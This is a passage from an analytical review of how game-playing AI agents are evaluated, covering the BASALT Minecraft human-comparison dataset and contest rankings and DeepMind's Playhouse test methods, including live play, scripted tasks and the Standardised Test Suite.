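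Researchers were still using BASALT demonstrations in 2026. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into two parts. The first is a video model that generates pictures of what should happen next, trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft video and then on the BASALT demonstrations for each task. The second part outputs the key presses and mouse movements that would make the game follow those pictures. It starts untrained and learns by trying to follow the pictures and recording what its own actions do. The agent therefore learns from the demonstrators' videos but not from their recorded key presses.

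Ryu and colleagues report that after five hours of play, this agent had the highest success rate of the methods they compared on the cave and waterfall tasks. Across all the tasks, they claim only that it beat every method without hand-written rules. They believe it is the first agent to make waterfalls through learned behaviour alone. These results are success rates, and two agents with the same rate could make waterfalls that differ greatly in beauty.

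### Larger collections and what they leave out

Several later gameplay collections are available, some covering many games. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists NVIDIA's NitroGen, Open-P2P, D2E and Gaming-500-Hours as training data. It lists benchmarks separately, and its own tests use three of those benchmarks, none of which is among the four collections. This suggests that researchers mainly use the new recordings for training, although a release such as NitroGen could also include its own tests. By contrast, *PLAICraft* (2025), which introduces a Minecraft dataset with recorded speech, credits BEDD with making evaluation more systematic.

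Liu and colleagues also point out that public recordings may lack clear task boundaries and a reliable sign that the player finished. They propose synthetic data as an alternative, so they have a reason to stress these faults, and they do not say which collections have them. The faults would matter a great deal for evaluation, because without a known start and end, nobody can work out how long people take over a task or what share complete it. BEDD's label is crude, but it records when a player decided to stop, and the written instructions show what the player was trying to do.

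Their own solution is to generate demonstrations with programs. A language model writes small games, each with a scripted player that can read the game's hidden state and a verifier that checks whether the player completed the task. Only successful episodes go into the training set. Before accepting a game, they also check that agents rarely succeed by standing idle, pressing keys at random or holding down the forward key, which would do very well on BEDD's movement proxy.

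These success labels are much more dependable than BEDD's, but the tasks are much simpler. The Minecraft part of the set contains 31,494 episodes in 26.9 hours, or about three seconds each, and covers mining, crafting and combat. A program can check whether a player has crafted a pickaxe. Using the same method for the waterfall task would require a program that can judge beauty.

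## The BASALT collection of pairwise human comparisons

The other half of BEDD consists of 3,049 comparisons in which raters judged matters that are hard to program, such as whose house better suited its village. The data is dense, meaning that each rater said which of two attempts was better and also answered several specific questions about them. The organisers collected the comparisons between November 2022 and January 2023 to decide the second BASALT contest.

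### The 2022 contest

The four tasks stayed the same, but entrants could now start from VPT, a network that OpenAI had trained on recorded gameplay and that could already move around and explore Minecraft. The organisers hoped that teams would fine-tune this network with human demonstrations or preferences, but they still allowed any method and offered separate research prizes for promising ideas that might not rank well.

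In their retrospective, Milani and colleagues report 504 submissions from 63 teams, up from 271 submissions from 37 teams in 2021. They credit part of the rise to an introductory task, making a diamond shovel, that did have a reward function. The number of teams that beat the baseline barely changed, so they suspect most newcomers had little experience.

### One judgment, step by step

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Only workers who had completed at least 10,000 jobs and had an acceptance rate of at least 99 percent could see the job. They then took a short multiple-choice quiz on Minecraft, with questions such as what a bed is for and which creatures can hurt the player. To pass, they had to get at least 65 percent of the answer boxes right, either by ticking a correct answer or by leaving a wrong one blank.

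This is a low threshold. A worker who ticked boxes at random would get half of them right on average, and one who ticked every box would score more than half, because most of the boxes are correct answers. The instructions also asked for at least five hours of experience with the game, but workers could simply claim to have it. The quiz probably kept out people who had never played, but it did not test whether workers could judge how well a house was placed.

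When a worker accepted the job, the software picked one of the four tasks at random. It then chose the two members of a pool of 17 whose comparison would most reduce the uncertainty in the TrueSkill ratings, and showed a video of each from the same seed. The pool consisted of 13 teams' agents, the behavioural cloning baseline, an agent that acted at random and the two human experts. The page called all of them "players". It also gave the task description and example videos of good attempts, with explanations of why they were good.

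Below the videos came the questions. This is the full list for the waterfall task:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Did this player create a waterfall? | Left, right or both |
| Did this player end the video while looking at a player-constructed waterfall? | Left, right or both |
| Which player moved more efficiently? | Left, draw, right or not applicable |
| Which player chose a better location for their waterfall? | Left, draw, right or not applicable |
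| Which player took a better "picture" of the waterfall? | Left, draw, right or not applicable |
| Which player seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)? | Left, draw, right or not applicable |
| Which player is better overall? | Left, right or draw |

Finally, the rater had to justify the overall verdict in at least 100 characters.

The task description calls for a beautiful waterfall, but no question is directly about its beauty. The closest questions are about the location and the picture. For both, raters were told to choose "draw" if neither player had built a waterfall or photographed one. A draw on these questions can therefore mean that two waterfalls were equally well placed or that there were no waterfalls. An analyst has to check the rater's answer to the first question to tell which.

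The lists for the other tasks follow the same pattern. For the animal pen, raters answered six factual questions: whether the player harmed the village, whether the pen was closed, whether it held at least two animals of one type, whether it held only that type, whether it had a gate and whether it stood next to a house. For the house, the only factual question was whether the player harmed the village. Raters also compared the two houses on location, resemblance to a house, stray blocks, choice of materials, style and looks, and compared how human-like the players seemed. Milani and colleagues left "human-like" undefined and suggested that later studies specify the kind of human, such as a novice or an expert.

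Including the overall verdict, each comparison produced seven answers for the waterfall, nine for the cave or house and eleven for the pen. Across all comparisons, that makes 27,905 answers. They provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers would, because one rater gave all the answers about a pair of videos in one sitting. The instructions also suggested using the specific questions to help decide the verdict. A rater who has just answered a question about unnecessary blocks may hold them against a house that would otherwise have won, so a different list of questions might have produced somewhat different winners.

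### Filtering the answers

The organisers removed 417 of the 3,466 answers they received, or 12 percent. They checked the written reasons for duplicates and irrelevant text, and excluded workers who gave the same answer every time. In their retrospective, Milani and colleagues say that asking for reasons helped substantially with this filtering, and they recommend it to future contests.

This kind of filter catches workers who write carelessly, but it would miss a worker who skims both videos and then writes a plausible sentence about one of them. Pairs with an obvious winner, such as a human player against the random agent, could have provided a further check, since a worker who often prefers the random agent is probably not watching. The release contains the removed answers and an anonymised list of the excluded workers, so anyone can recompute the ranking with them included to see whether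 the filter changed it.

The remaining 3,049 comparisons came from 65 workers. About ten of them made more than 100 each, together at least a third of the total, and the busiest made around a tenth. The organisers consider this a healthy diversity. It is a clear improvement on 2021, when they thanked eight people for all of the comparisons, but a few people's tastes still strongly influence the data.

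### Cost and viewing time

The organisers spent $14,849 on the comparisons, or $4.87 per valid comparison and 53 cents per answer. At the standard payment of $3.75 per job, all 3,466 jobs would have cost about $13,000. The rest includes bonuses for workers who helped find faults in the form, and presumably Amazon's fees.

The payment for each comparison was based on an expected 15 minutes of work at $15 an hour. Milani and colleagues report that workers took 5.12 minutes on average, so they earned about $44 an hour. (Their table of total times implies a slightly longer average, 5.4 minutes.) At the intended hourly rate, 5.12 minutes of work would have cost $1.28. It is unknown whether the lower payment would have attracted equally careful raters.

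Raters spent an average of 6.3 minutes on each house comparison, which included two videos, nine answers and a written reason. An agent that never ends its own episode runs until the time limit, which is twelve minutes on the house task. Unless the organisers sped up the videos, many raters must have skipped through them. Skipping does no harm when an agent stares at a wall for ten minutes, but it could affect answers to the question about harming the village, because an agent can break a fence or hit a villager in a second.

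Times also varied widely, with a standard deviation between four and a bit over five minutes, depending on the task. BEDD labels these figures as standard errors, but this must be a mistake, because a standard error of 271 seconds across 722 cave comparisons would imply a standard deviation of about two hours.

### Draw rates

| Task | Comparisons | Hours of rating | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
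| Cave | 722 | 60 | 201 | 28% |
| Waterfall | 682 | 56 | 210 | 31% |
| Pen | 914 | 81 | 404 | 44% |
| House | 731 | 76 | 320 | 44% |
| Total | 3,049 | 273 | 1,135 | 37% |

Because more than a third of the comparisons were draws, each comparison that produced a winner cost $7.76. The organisers collected extra comparisons for the pen and house tasks, where draws were most common, until those rankings became more stable.

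They interpret the higher draw rates on the pen and house tasks as a sign that the agents were harder to tell apart. This is probably right, since few agents could build anything. But the method of choosing pairs also affects the draw rate, because it favours agents with similar or uncertain ratings, and similar agents draw more often. Two agents picked at random from the pool would probably have drawn less than 44 percent of the time.

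Draws carry some information, although the organisers call them uninformative. A draw between two agents with very different ratings moves those ratings closer together. The specific answers can also show whether both agents did well or both failed, which the 2021 verdicts did not show. For example, if a rater calls a draw and reports that neither player made a waterfall, both failed. Milani and colleagues do not publish this breakdown, but it would be simple to calculate from the released answers.

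### The ranking

The organisers standardised the TrueSkill ratings for each task with the 2021 formula, including its floor. These are the results for the human players, the top three teams, the two teams that learned from people's preferences, the cloning baseline and the random agent:

| | Average | Waterfall | House | Cave | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.46 |
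| Human player 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.20 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.57 | −0.41 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.16 | −1.80 | −1.14 |

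GoUp led because it did well on the waterfall and house tasks. It used VPT to move around, its own detectors to find a suitable spot and scripts to build. For the house, a program identified the current building stage from the image, then ran a fixed sequence of moves for a pillar, a wall or a door. No team had made much progress on the house task in 2021.

KAIROS had won in 2021 with its own scripts. In 2022 it followed the spirit of the contest more closely. People compared videos of the agent while it trained, and the team used a Bradley-Terry model to turn their choices into a reward. KABasalt also aimed to learn a reward from people's preferences. Both teams received research prizes, but they finished marginally below plain behavioural cloning. The differences are too small to show that learning from preferences made the agents worse, but there is no sign that it helped. In their retrospective,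 Milani and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between rewarding good behaviour and rewarding good research. Raters who watch videos can judge only the behaviour, so a ranking based on their answers will favour whichever method works best at the time, even if it relies heavily on hand-written code.

The scores can't be compared directly with those from 2021, when KAIROS won with 0.67, because a standardised score depends on who else is in the pool, and the 2022 pool seems to have included the human players and the random agent. The evidence is that the 15 published averages add up to 1.62, whereas scores standardised over a whole pool should add up to zero. BEDD counts 13 teams, while the retrospective lists only 11, and two more agents with an average score of about −0.8 would bring the total to zero. Most likely, two weak teams took part in the comparisons and the organisers left them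 out of the published table.

The retrospective contains some other slips. The text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but its four task scores add up to 2.91. Another table lists 11 teams as scoring higher than the baselines, but only eight teams rank above behavioural cloning in the final ranking. The count of 11 may come from an earlier stage of the contest. None of this affects the order of the top teams.

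### What the specific questions added

Milani and colleagues analyzed the specific questions for six members of the pool: the two human players, GoUp, UniTeam, the cloning baseline and the random agent. They report that no program did better than the human players on any question.

According to the raters, GoUp made waterfalls at a rate closer to that of the human players, but it did much worse on everything else, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. These specific answers suggest that a developer would do better to work on what the agent does after emptying the bucket. A developer who knew only that GoUp had lost to a human player might have tried to improve its bucket handling instead.

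The cave task gave a similar hint. Raters thought GoUp searched reasonably well and went to places where caves are likely, yet it often failed to find one. Milani and colleagues suggest that the weak part was the detector that recognises caves in the picture. This is plausible, but the ratings don't prove it, because raters see only where the agent goes, not the detector's output. The developers could check by running the detector on the recorded videos.

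Milani and colleagues recommend using the random agent to check that raters' answers make sense, since it should score badly on every question except the one about harming the village. An agent that does almost nothing will rarely damage a house or attack a villager, so it can get an excellent score for avoiding harm. The answers about harm are therefore of little use for judging agents that don't also build something.

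Only 394 of the 3,049 comparisons were between two of these six, so each had on average about 33 comparisons with the other five on each of the four tasks. Large differences, such as those between human players and programs, should still be reliable with this little data, but small differences between two programs on a single question may not be.

### How far the raters agreed

BEDD includes no measure of agreement between raters, such as Cohen's kappa. As far as the published protocol shows, its organisers did not plan for several people to judge the same two videos. This is a serious gap because researchers might use the collection to train or test automated judges. If two people agree on which house is better only 70 percent of the time, nobody should expect a model judge to match an individual rater much more often than that.

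The released data may fill the gap, because each record names the two videos. With 17 members in the pool and 11 test seeds per task, there are 136 × 11 = 1,496 possible pairs of videos per task, if each member has one video for each seed. If the organisers had drawn their comparisons at random from these, there would be nearly 800 pairs of judgments in which both judgments concern the same two videos. The real number is probably higher, because the software repeatedly selected closely matched agents. Some of these pairs would come from a single worker and would measure that worker's consistency instead of agreement between workers, but several hundred others should remain.

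An analyst would have to interpret the result with care. The overall verdict has three possible answers, so two raters answering at random, with draws 37 percent of the time, would agree about a third of the time. The repeated pairs would also tend to be the hardest to judge, because the two agents were nearly equal, so agreement on them would understate agreement on easier pairs, such as a human player and a program that stands still.

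Milani and colleagues also collected no demographic details about BEDD's raters, partly to protect their privacy, and name this as a limitation. Researchers therefore can't use the data to check whether, for example, experienced players prefer different houses from newcomers. The raters were an unusual group, because the screening required them to have completed at least 10,000 online jobs. They may be good at following instructions, but there is no particular reason to think their aesthetic preferences are typical.

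### The written reasons

The raters' reasons for their choices total about 114,000 words, or 37 per comparison. Milani and colleagues published one randomly chosen reason for each task. In the waterfall example, the rater preferred a player who "didn't finish the tasks" because the other could not even climb the mountain. In the house example, the winner had built a house out of the wrong type of block. The reasons are probably the most underused part of the collection, since they record what raters noticed without a list to prompt them.

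The published analysis of the reasons is much less informative. Software labelled each reason as positive, neutral or negative in tone. About 92 percent of the reasons were positive for the two human players, against 63 percent for the random agent. But each reason discusses two players, and its single label counts towards both, even when the rater praises one and criticises the other. One rater, for example, wrote that the left player met all the requirements while the right one "did nothing". The labels distinguished the human players from the programs, but not one program from another. They showed no significant difference between the random agent and the cloning baseline, although the raters' verdicts put them a full point apart.

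The tables of tone also contradict each other. For the cave task, BEDD's main text gives 14 percent of the reasons as neutral and 7 percent as negative, but the appendix gives 7 percent as neutral and 14 percent as negative. The appendix is correct, because its figures exactly reproduce the chi-square statistic of 2.69 that Milani and colleagues obtained when they used the same data to test for a difference between the cave and waterfall tasks. The main text's figures would give about 44.

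The neutral and negative columns are also swapped between the main text and the appendix for all six players and agents analysed. For the random agent, the main text lists 29 percent of the reasons as neutral and 8 percent as negative, while the appendix lists 8 percent as neutral and 28 percent as negative. The significance tests can't show which version is correct here, because swapping the two labels for everyone doesn't change the statistic. The appendix is more believable, because only about 9 percent of the reasons in the whole collection are neutral and 23 percent are negative.

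These figures probably cover every comparison in which each of the six took part, although according to the text they come only from the 394 comparisons among the six. For the first human player, 91.55, 2.11 and 6.34 percent correspond to 130, 3 and 9 reasons out of 142. The same calculation for all six gives about 1,920 appearances, but 394 comparisons contain only 788. If the figures do cover every comparison, the human players appeared 142 and 243 times and the cloning baseline 411 times, as one would expect from software that avoids comparisons with a predictable winner.

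### Newer agents on the same tasks

When Milani and colleagues released BEDD in 2023, they described the comparisons as a fixed, preliminary leaderboard and stressed how far the agents were behind people. In the abstract of their 2024 workshop version, they no longer mention a leaderboard and call the collection a resource for developing algorithms and assessing their performance. The gap they measured is now a historical result about agents from 2022. Adding a new agent to the ranking requires paying raters to compare it with the old ones.

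Ryu and colleagues took a cheaper route in October 2026. They tested their agent, Mirror, which learns to follow the pictures that a video model generates, by counting how often it passed each task. They compared it with the human players, several entries from 2022 and four more recent Minecraft models that act on written instructions:

| | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
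| Mirror, with recorded human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, without them | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of the four instruction-following models | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioural cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the cave task, programs now perform nearly as well as people. On the pen and house tasks, every agent in the comparison that relied only on learning still failed every time. Ryu and colleagues did not include any general-purpose commercial AI model in the comparison.

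The programs were tested on few attempts. Their success rates are all multiples of one eleventh, which matches the 11 test seeds, so a single attempt changes a rate by about nine percentage points. Mirror's 82 percent on the cave task is nine successes, and UniTeam's 64 percent is seven. On the waterfall task, Mirror without recorded actions succeeded four times and behavioural cloning never did, but a split this uneven would occur about 9 percent of the time if the two were equally good. That version of Mirror also only tied with GoUp on the waterfall task.

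The two ways of measuring performance can be compared directly for agents that appear in both. They mostly agree on the cave task, where UniTeam leads GoUp on both measures and behavioural cloning is well behind. They differ sharply on the house task. GoUp passed 91 percent of the time, almost as often as people, but its rating was 1.11, compared with 2.28 and 2.34 for the human players. The raters evidently thought its scripted houses were much worse than the ones people built.

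The ratings also distinguish between agents with the same pass rate. UniTeam and behavioural cloning both failed the house task on every seed, but UniTeam's rating was 0.46 higher. Raters must have based this preference on something other than a finished house, such as how sensibly the agent moved. The difference in ratings may help a developer looking for early signs of progress, but it isn't evidence of skill at building.

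Newer tests of the waterfall task help explain what the raters saw in 2022. Ryu and colleagues found that GoUp's script could empty the bucket and then freeze once the agent was underwater, leaving it unable to take a scenic picture of the waterfall it had made. Mirror often got out of the water, which Ryu and colleagues attribute to what its video model had learned from human play. They also describe its waterfalls as varied and similar to those people make. Their pass rates don't test that claim, but raters could test it by comparing Mirror's videos with the human players' videos on the same seeds.

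## DeepMind's Playhouse tests built from recorded human play

Raters in the BASALT contests judged four fixed tasks, while DeepMind's researchers worked on an agent that does whatever the person playing alongside it asks. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues introduced their test world, the Playhouse, in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). It is a simulated house whose rooms, furniture and toys change from one episode to the next. Two players share it, each controlling a virtual robot that can move around, pick things up and type messages. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers.

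The team could not write a reward function for the Playhouse because the setter can ask for almost anything. Over time, the team evaluated agents in four other ways: live play with people, prediction of recorded human actions, scripted tasks, and the Standardised Test Suite, a fixed set of situations from human play.

The team first recorded people playing in pairs, one as the setter and the other as the solver. Setters might have repeated a few favourite requests, so in many episodes the software gave them a prompt, such as to ask for an object, and they turned it into a specific instruction. In other episodes they chose freely. One setter asked the solver to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled towards a clock. The recordings contain about 310,000 five-minute episodes, or 2.94 years of play, roughly 70 times as much as the BASALT collection. The team trained an agent called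 MIA on them, mainly by behavioural cloning.

### Live play and its cost

In a live test, a person plays the setter, the agent plays the solver, and the person marks whether the agent succeeded. This is the closest of the four methods to how people would use such an agent, so the team treated it as the gold standard. MIA succeeded just over 70 percent of the time, about three quarters of the human success rate in the same role.

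Live tests take a lot of time. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), in which the same team compared its methods, reports an average of about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or some 183 hours of play. Setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions per episode, or about 7,700 attempts per agent. With that many, chance should shift an agent's success rate by only about one percentage point.

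The bigger problem is that setters don't ask every agent for the same things. Requests vary between people and between sessions, and setters tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 90 percent of easy instructions and 50 percent of hard ones, and a weak agent on 70 and 20 percent. If both get an equal mix, they score 70 and 45 percent. If setters instead make 80 percent of the weak agent's instructions easy, it scores 60 percent, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 10. If they give it only easy instructions, it scores 70 percent, the same as the strong agent on an equal mix.

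The team did not publish an estimate of this drift. Running more episodes would not remove it, because setters would adapt in those episodes too. An evaluator could reduce it by giving every agent the same instructions, or at least by recording how hard each instruction was.

Live play also requires an agent that can keep up with a person. Many of the team's agents ran at about half real-time speed, and its best agent in 2022 was too large for live tests.

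### Predicting what a person did

One test needs no further human time once the recordings exist. Researchers hold back some recordings from training and calculate the probability that the agent gives to each action the person took. Behavioural cloning maximises this same probability during training.

This score gives every moment the same weight. A null action, in which the player does nothing, counts as much as the grasp on which the whole task depends. Players in the Playhouse recordings were idle 69 percent of the time on average. Suppose an instruction takes 1,000 recorded moments, and only one of them is a decisive grasp:

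| | Probability given to each routine action | Probability given to the grasp | Total log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.01 | −109.9 |
| Agent B | 0.89 | 0.90 | −116.5 |

Agent A gets the better score because it is very slightly better at predicting idling and walking, even though it would almost never pick up the object.

The metric also tests agents only in situations that a person reached. When an agent acts for itself, a small mistake can put it in a situation that no human player reached, and a good prediction score doesn't show whether it can recover. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which describes the Playroom, a one-room forerunner of the Playhouse, the team gave some agents extra practice at acting for themselves, with a second network rewarding them when it could not distinguish their behaviour from a person's. These agents did better on tasks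 than agents trained only on recordings, but were worse at predicting human actions.

DeepMind's 2021 Playhouse experiments produced a similar result. Developers often stop training when an agent's error on held-out recordings is lowest, to keep it from memorising the training data. In these experiments, agents stopped at that point always did worse than agents trained for longer, both on scripted tasks and in live play, so the lowest prediction error did not identify the best agent.

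### Scripted tasks

The scripted tests covered six skills: going somewhere, lifting an object, placing one object near another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. A program issued the instruction and checked the result. The tests were fast and showed developers which skills an agent lacked.

However, the team had to write the checks, which brought back the difficulties of writing a reward function. They had to decide how high an agent must lift an object, whether that height should be different for a table, and whether to accept "cyan" when the listed answer was "blue". Correcting the check for counting changed scores by up to 30 percent. Even people did not score perfectly on these tasks, partly because the checks did not always match what they considered success.

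Scripted tasks are also easy to train for. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the team trained one agent with the scripted checks as its reward. The agent did well on the six scripted tasks but poorly on situations from real human play.

### Replaying the setter

The team's early work on the Playroom suggested a compromise that used recorded human instructions instead of a live human. Software rebuilt the room from a recorded episode and replayed everything the setter had done, while the agent played the solver. Raters then watched a video, which they could skip through, and marked whether the agent had succeeded. The team collected around 10,000 marked episodes per agent.

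For comparison, people also played 27,895 live episodes with four agents. The best agent succeeded 57.0 percent of the time with replayed setters and 59.0 percent with live ones, and both methods ranked the agents in the same order. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* suggests that live scores may have been slightly higher because a live setter can step out of the agent's way.

This is good evidence that a replayed instruction can stand in for a live one, but it has limits. Raters scored the live episodes from recordings too, so the experiment did not test whether a viewer agrees with the person who gave the instruction. The agents were also easy to rank, since with replayed setters plain behavioural cloning succeeded 20 percent of the time and the best agent 57 percent. And the team left out two kinds of request that replay handles badly, one of which was requests to hand something to the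 setter.

### The Standardised Test Suite, step by step

The suite turned this idea into a fixed test for the Playhouse. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a moment from a recording of two people playing. They call the situation a scenario.
2. Software restores the house and replays the events leading up to that moment. The agent receives the same pictures and messages as the human solver, but its robot repeats the human's actions.
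3. At a set point, for example just after the instruction, the agent takes control for a fixed length of time.
4. Software records what the agent does, which the team calls a continuation. The agent attempts each scenario ten times, because its choices are partly random.
5. Raters watch the videos and place a single marker at the first success or the first failure.
6. The agent's score is the share of its continuations that succeeded.

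The first version had 16 categories, such as lifting objects and answering yes/no questions, with ten scenarios in each. Each agent continued every scenario ten times, producing 1,600 videos per agent. The researchers went through a month of recordings held out from training and used their own judgment to pick both easy and hard scenarios.

In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a cushion. It had evidently connected some of the words with the right objects, but raters give this attempt the same mark as an agent that stands still. Researchers can recover some of the lost detail by watching the videos or breaking the score down by category.

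All agents face the same 160 scenarios, so nobody can make the test easier for a weak agent. Idle moments affect the score only if they stop the agent from finishing. A human rater can accept "cyan" as an answer.

The suite rewards lucky guesses. An agent with no vision answered questions reasonably well, probably because many have only a few likely answers, but it failed almost completely at following instructions. The team did not correct for guessing and left that to future work.

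### What the suite saved

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the suite took less than a sixth of the human hours that live play did. Live play took 183 hours per agent, so the suite took at most about 31. The team evaluated more than 500 agents with the suite. Testing 500 agents live would have taken over 90,000 hours.

The team says the suite saves time because marking a video is faster than playing an episode. But 31 hours for 1,600 videos is up to 69 seconds each, while 183 hours for 7,700 live instructions is about 86 seconds each. On these rough figures, most of the saving came from collecting fewer marks. Fewer are enough because differences between agents' scores no longer depend on which instructions each agent happened to receive.

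The hours don't include all the work. The researchers also had to find the scenarios, once per version, and to build and maintain software that could restore the exact state of the simulation at any point in a recording. The team describes this software as a significant engineering investment. Restoring a physical room in the same way would be very hard.

The recorded setter also can't react to the agent, so it stands still and silent after the agent takes over, even if the agent sensibly asks which candle the setter means. The suite therefore can't properly test a conversation, or a task in which the setter has to take an object from the solver.

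### How well each method tracked live play

To compare the methods, the team ranked its agents with each method and calculated the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the one from live play. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | Who judges success | Correlation with live play |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human actions | Nobody | 0.46 |
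| Scripted tasks | A program | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | Raters watching videos | 0.81 |

The order is as expected, but the sample was small. The published p-values are consistent with about 19 agents, which gives rough 95 percent intervals of 0.56 to 0.92 for the suite and 0.26 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks. The suite is probably the better guide, but these figures alone aren't enough to establish that.

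The agents were all variants of MIA, and some were deliberately weakened, such as the agent without vision. Nearly any sensible test can distinguish a blind agent from the best one, so including weakened agents raises the correlation. The suite may be less reliable for comparing two similar agents, which is what developers usually want to do.

Setters went easier on weaker agents in live play, so it is also unclear what a perfect correlation between the suite and live play would mean. If the two give different results for a pair of agents, the suite's result could be the correct one.

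The correlation could also weaken with use. After testing 500 agents, developers will have kept many changes because they helped on these 160 scenarios, and some of those changes may not help elsewhere. The team recognised that it would have to keep checking the suite against live play. It planned to add scenarios in numbered versions so that it could still score new agents on earlier versions.

### Mistakes by raters and by human players

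The team mixed reference episodes with known answers into the raters' work. Raters reached a balanced accuracy of close to 90 percent on these episodes. Balanced accuracy averages the share of true successes that raters mark as successes and the share of true failures that they mark as failures, so a rater who passes every episode gets 50 percent regardless of how many are successes.

The team concluded that rating errors add little variance to the scores, which is reasonable because random errors mostly average out over 1,600 videos. But these errors also pull scores towards the middle. If raters misjudge 10 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, an agent that always succeeds scores 90 percent, one that always fails scores 10 percent, and a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 16. The ranking stays the same. The real errors can't be spread this evenly, since expert human players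 scored close to 100 percent on the suite. Raters probably make most of their mistakes on borderline attempts.

The average human player scored only about 73 percent. To find out why, the researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures:

| Cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Player made no attempt | 25 |
| Player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player ran out of time | 13 |
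| Player could not control the robot | 2 |
| Rater applied the criteria too strictly | 15 |
| Answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| Rater marked a success as a failure | 11 |

The last three causes account for 41 of the 100. If all 41 attempts deserved a pass, the human average would rise from 73 to about 84 percent. The true figure could be lower, because the researchers did not report a similar review of attempts marked as successes.

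The 25 attempts in which the player did nothing matter just as much when comparing agents with people. They make up about 7 percent of all human attempts, so an agent can gain several points on the average person by trying every time. By 2022 the team's agents had roughly reached the human average, but this did not make them as capable as a person who was paying attention. The expert score is a better standard, as it was in the Minecraft rankings.

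The 2020 paper also measured how often raters agreed. For episodes with several marks, the team took the majority answer as correct and counted how many individual marks matched it. For human players, the share was 88 percent in one role and 92 percent in the other. The text and the appendix assign these figures to opposite roles. The appendix is probably right, because its labels give the agent without vision near-perfect agreement as a solver, which is expected since it almost always failed in that role. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because each mark helps decide the majority it is compared with. Three raters who tossed coins would match their own majority 75 percent of the time.

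### Marking success instead of comparing agents

The team asked raters to mark each agent's continuation separately. Because the suite gives every agent the same starting point, the team could instead have asked them to compare two agents' continuations side by side.

With this method, a new agent needs only its own 1,600 marks, and nobody has to choose its opponents. Unlike a rating from the Minecraft contests, the score also has a plain meaning, since a success rate of 60 percent means that the agent did what the setter wanted in six out of ten attempts.

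One disadvantage is that raters must share a standard for success. Fifteen of the 100 reviewed failures came from raters who were too strict, for example about whether a potted plant lying on its side could be part of a row. When two agents both succeed, the success marks also don't show which did so more gracefully, although their positions show which was faster.

In 2020 the team tried more detailed marks, with raters drawing a curve to show how well the solver was doing over time. The team found this slow, and raters had trouble being consistent with one another and across different kinds of task, so it switched to a single threshold for success. This supports the BASALT organisers' worry that raters struggle to use a graded scale consistently, although the team published no measurements of the problem.

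In its later work on training from human feedback, the team gave a further reason to avoid comparing whole episodes. Two free-form episodes may have different rooms, conversations and tasks, which leaves little basis for judging which went better. Long episodes soon diverge even when they start the same way. Raters therefore watched one episode at a time and marked the moments when the agent made clear progress or a clear mistake. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

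The team then treated these marks as comparisons between two moments in the same episode. A positive mark between an earlier and a later moment means that the rater prefers the later one. A network learned to assign each moment a value U so that

P(later moment preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(earlier) − U(later)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with moments in place of agents and exp(U) as the strength. The agent's reward at each step was the change in U. The method depends on raters recognising progress. If an agent has to move a box before it can reach a toy, a rater may mark the move as a mistake.

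### Later suites

The team built a second suite of 162 scenarios, again with ten continuations each, to test the agent trained on this reward. These scenarios came from episodes in which people played with an agent and deliberately made requests they expected to be hard for it. The new agent scored significantly higher than one trained only by imitation. In live play it succeeded 89 percent of the time, which is over 90 percent of the human success rate.

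Choosing scenarios this way keeps a test difficult as agents improve, but it can favour newer agents. People trying to trip up one agent will look for its weaknesses, and a successor with different weaknesses may handle the same requests more easily. If the setters were challenging the imitation agent, or one much like it, the suite would exaggerate the improvement. The live result is somewhat reassuring because those setters chose new requests.

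The team made another suite to test a single request, building a tower. It trained an agent on human feedback, collected more feedback on that agent and trained again. The agent's score rose after each round, and after the second it exceeded that of human players. Beating the human score may be less impressive than it sounds, because the human average on the original suite included many attempts in which the player did nothing.

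The team also hoped to replace the raters. In 2020 it had trained a network on raters' marks of human episodes and used it to judge agents. On individual episodes by the best agent, the network's balanced accuracy was only 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. But its estimates of each agent's overall success rate closely followed the raters', with an R² of 0.92 across a wide range of agents. The network was therefore far more useful for ranking agents of very different ability than for judging individual attempts.

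DeepMind did not release the environment, the recordings or the rating software, so other researchers could not run the suite on their own agents. It offered the design as a model for others to copy.

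## The Navigation Turing Test and judgments of human-likeness

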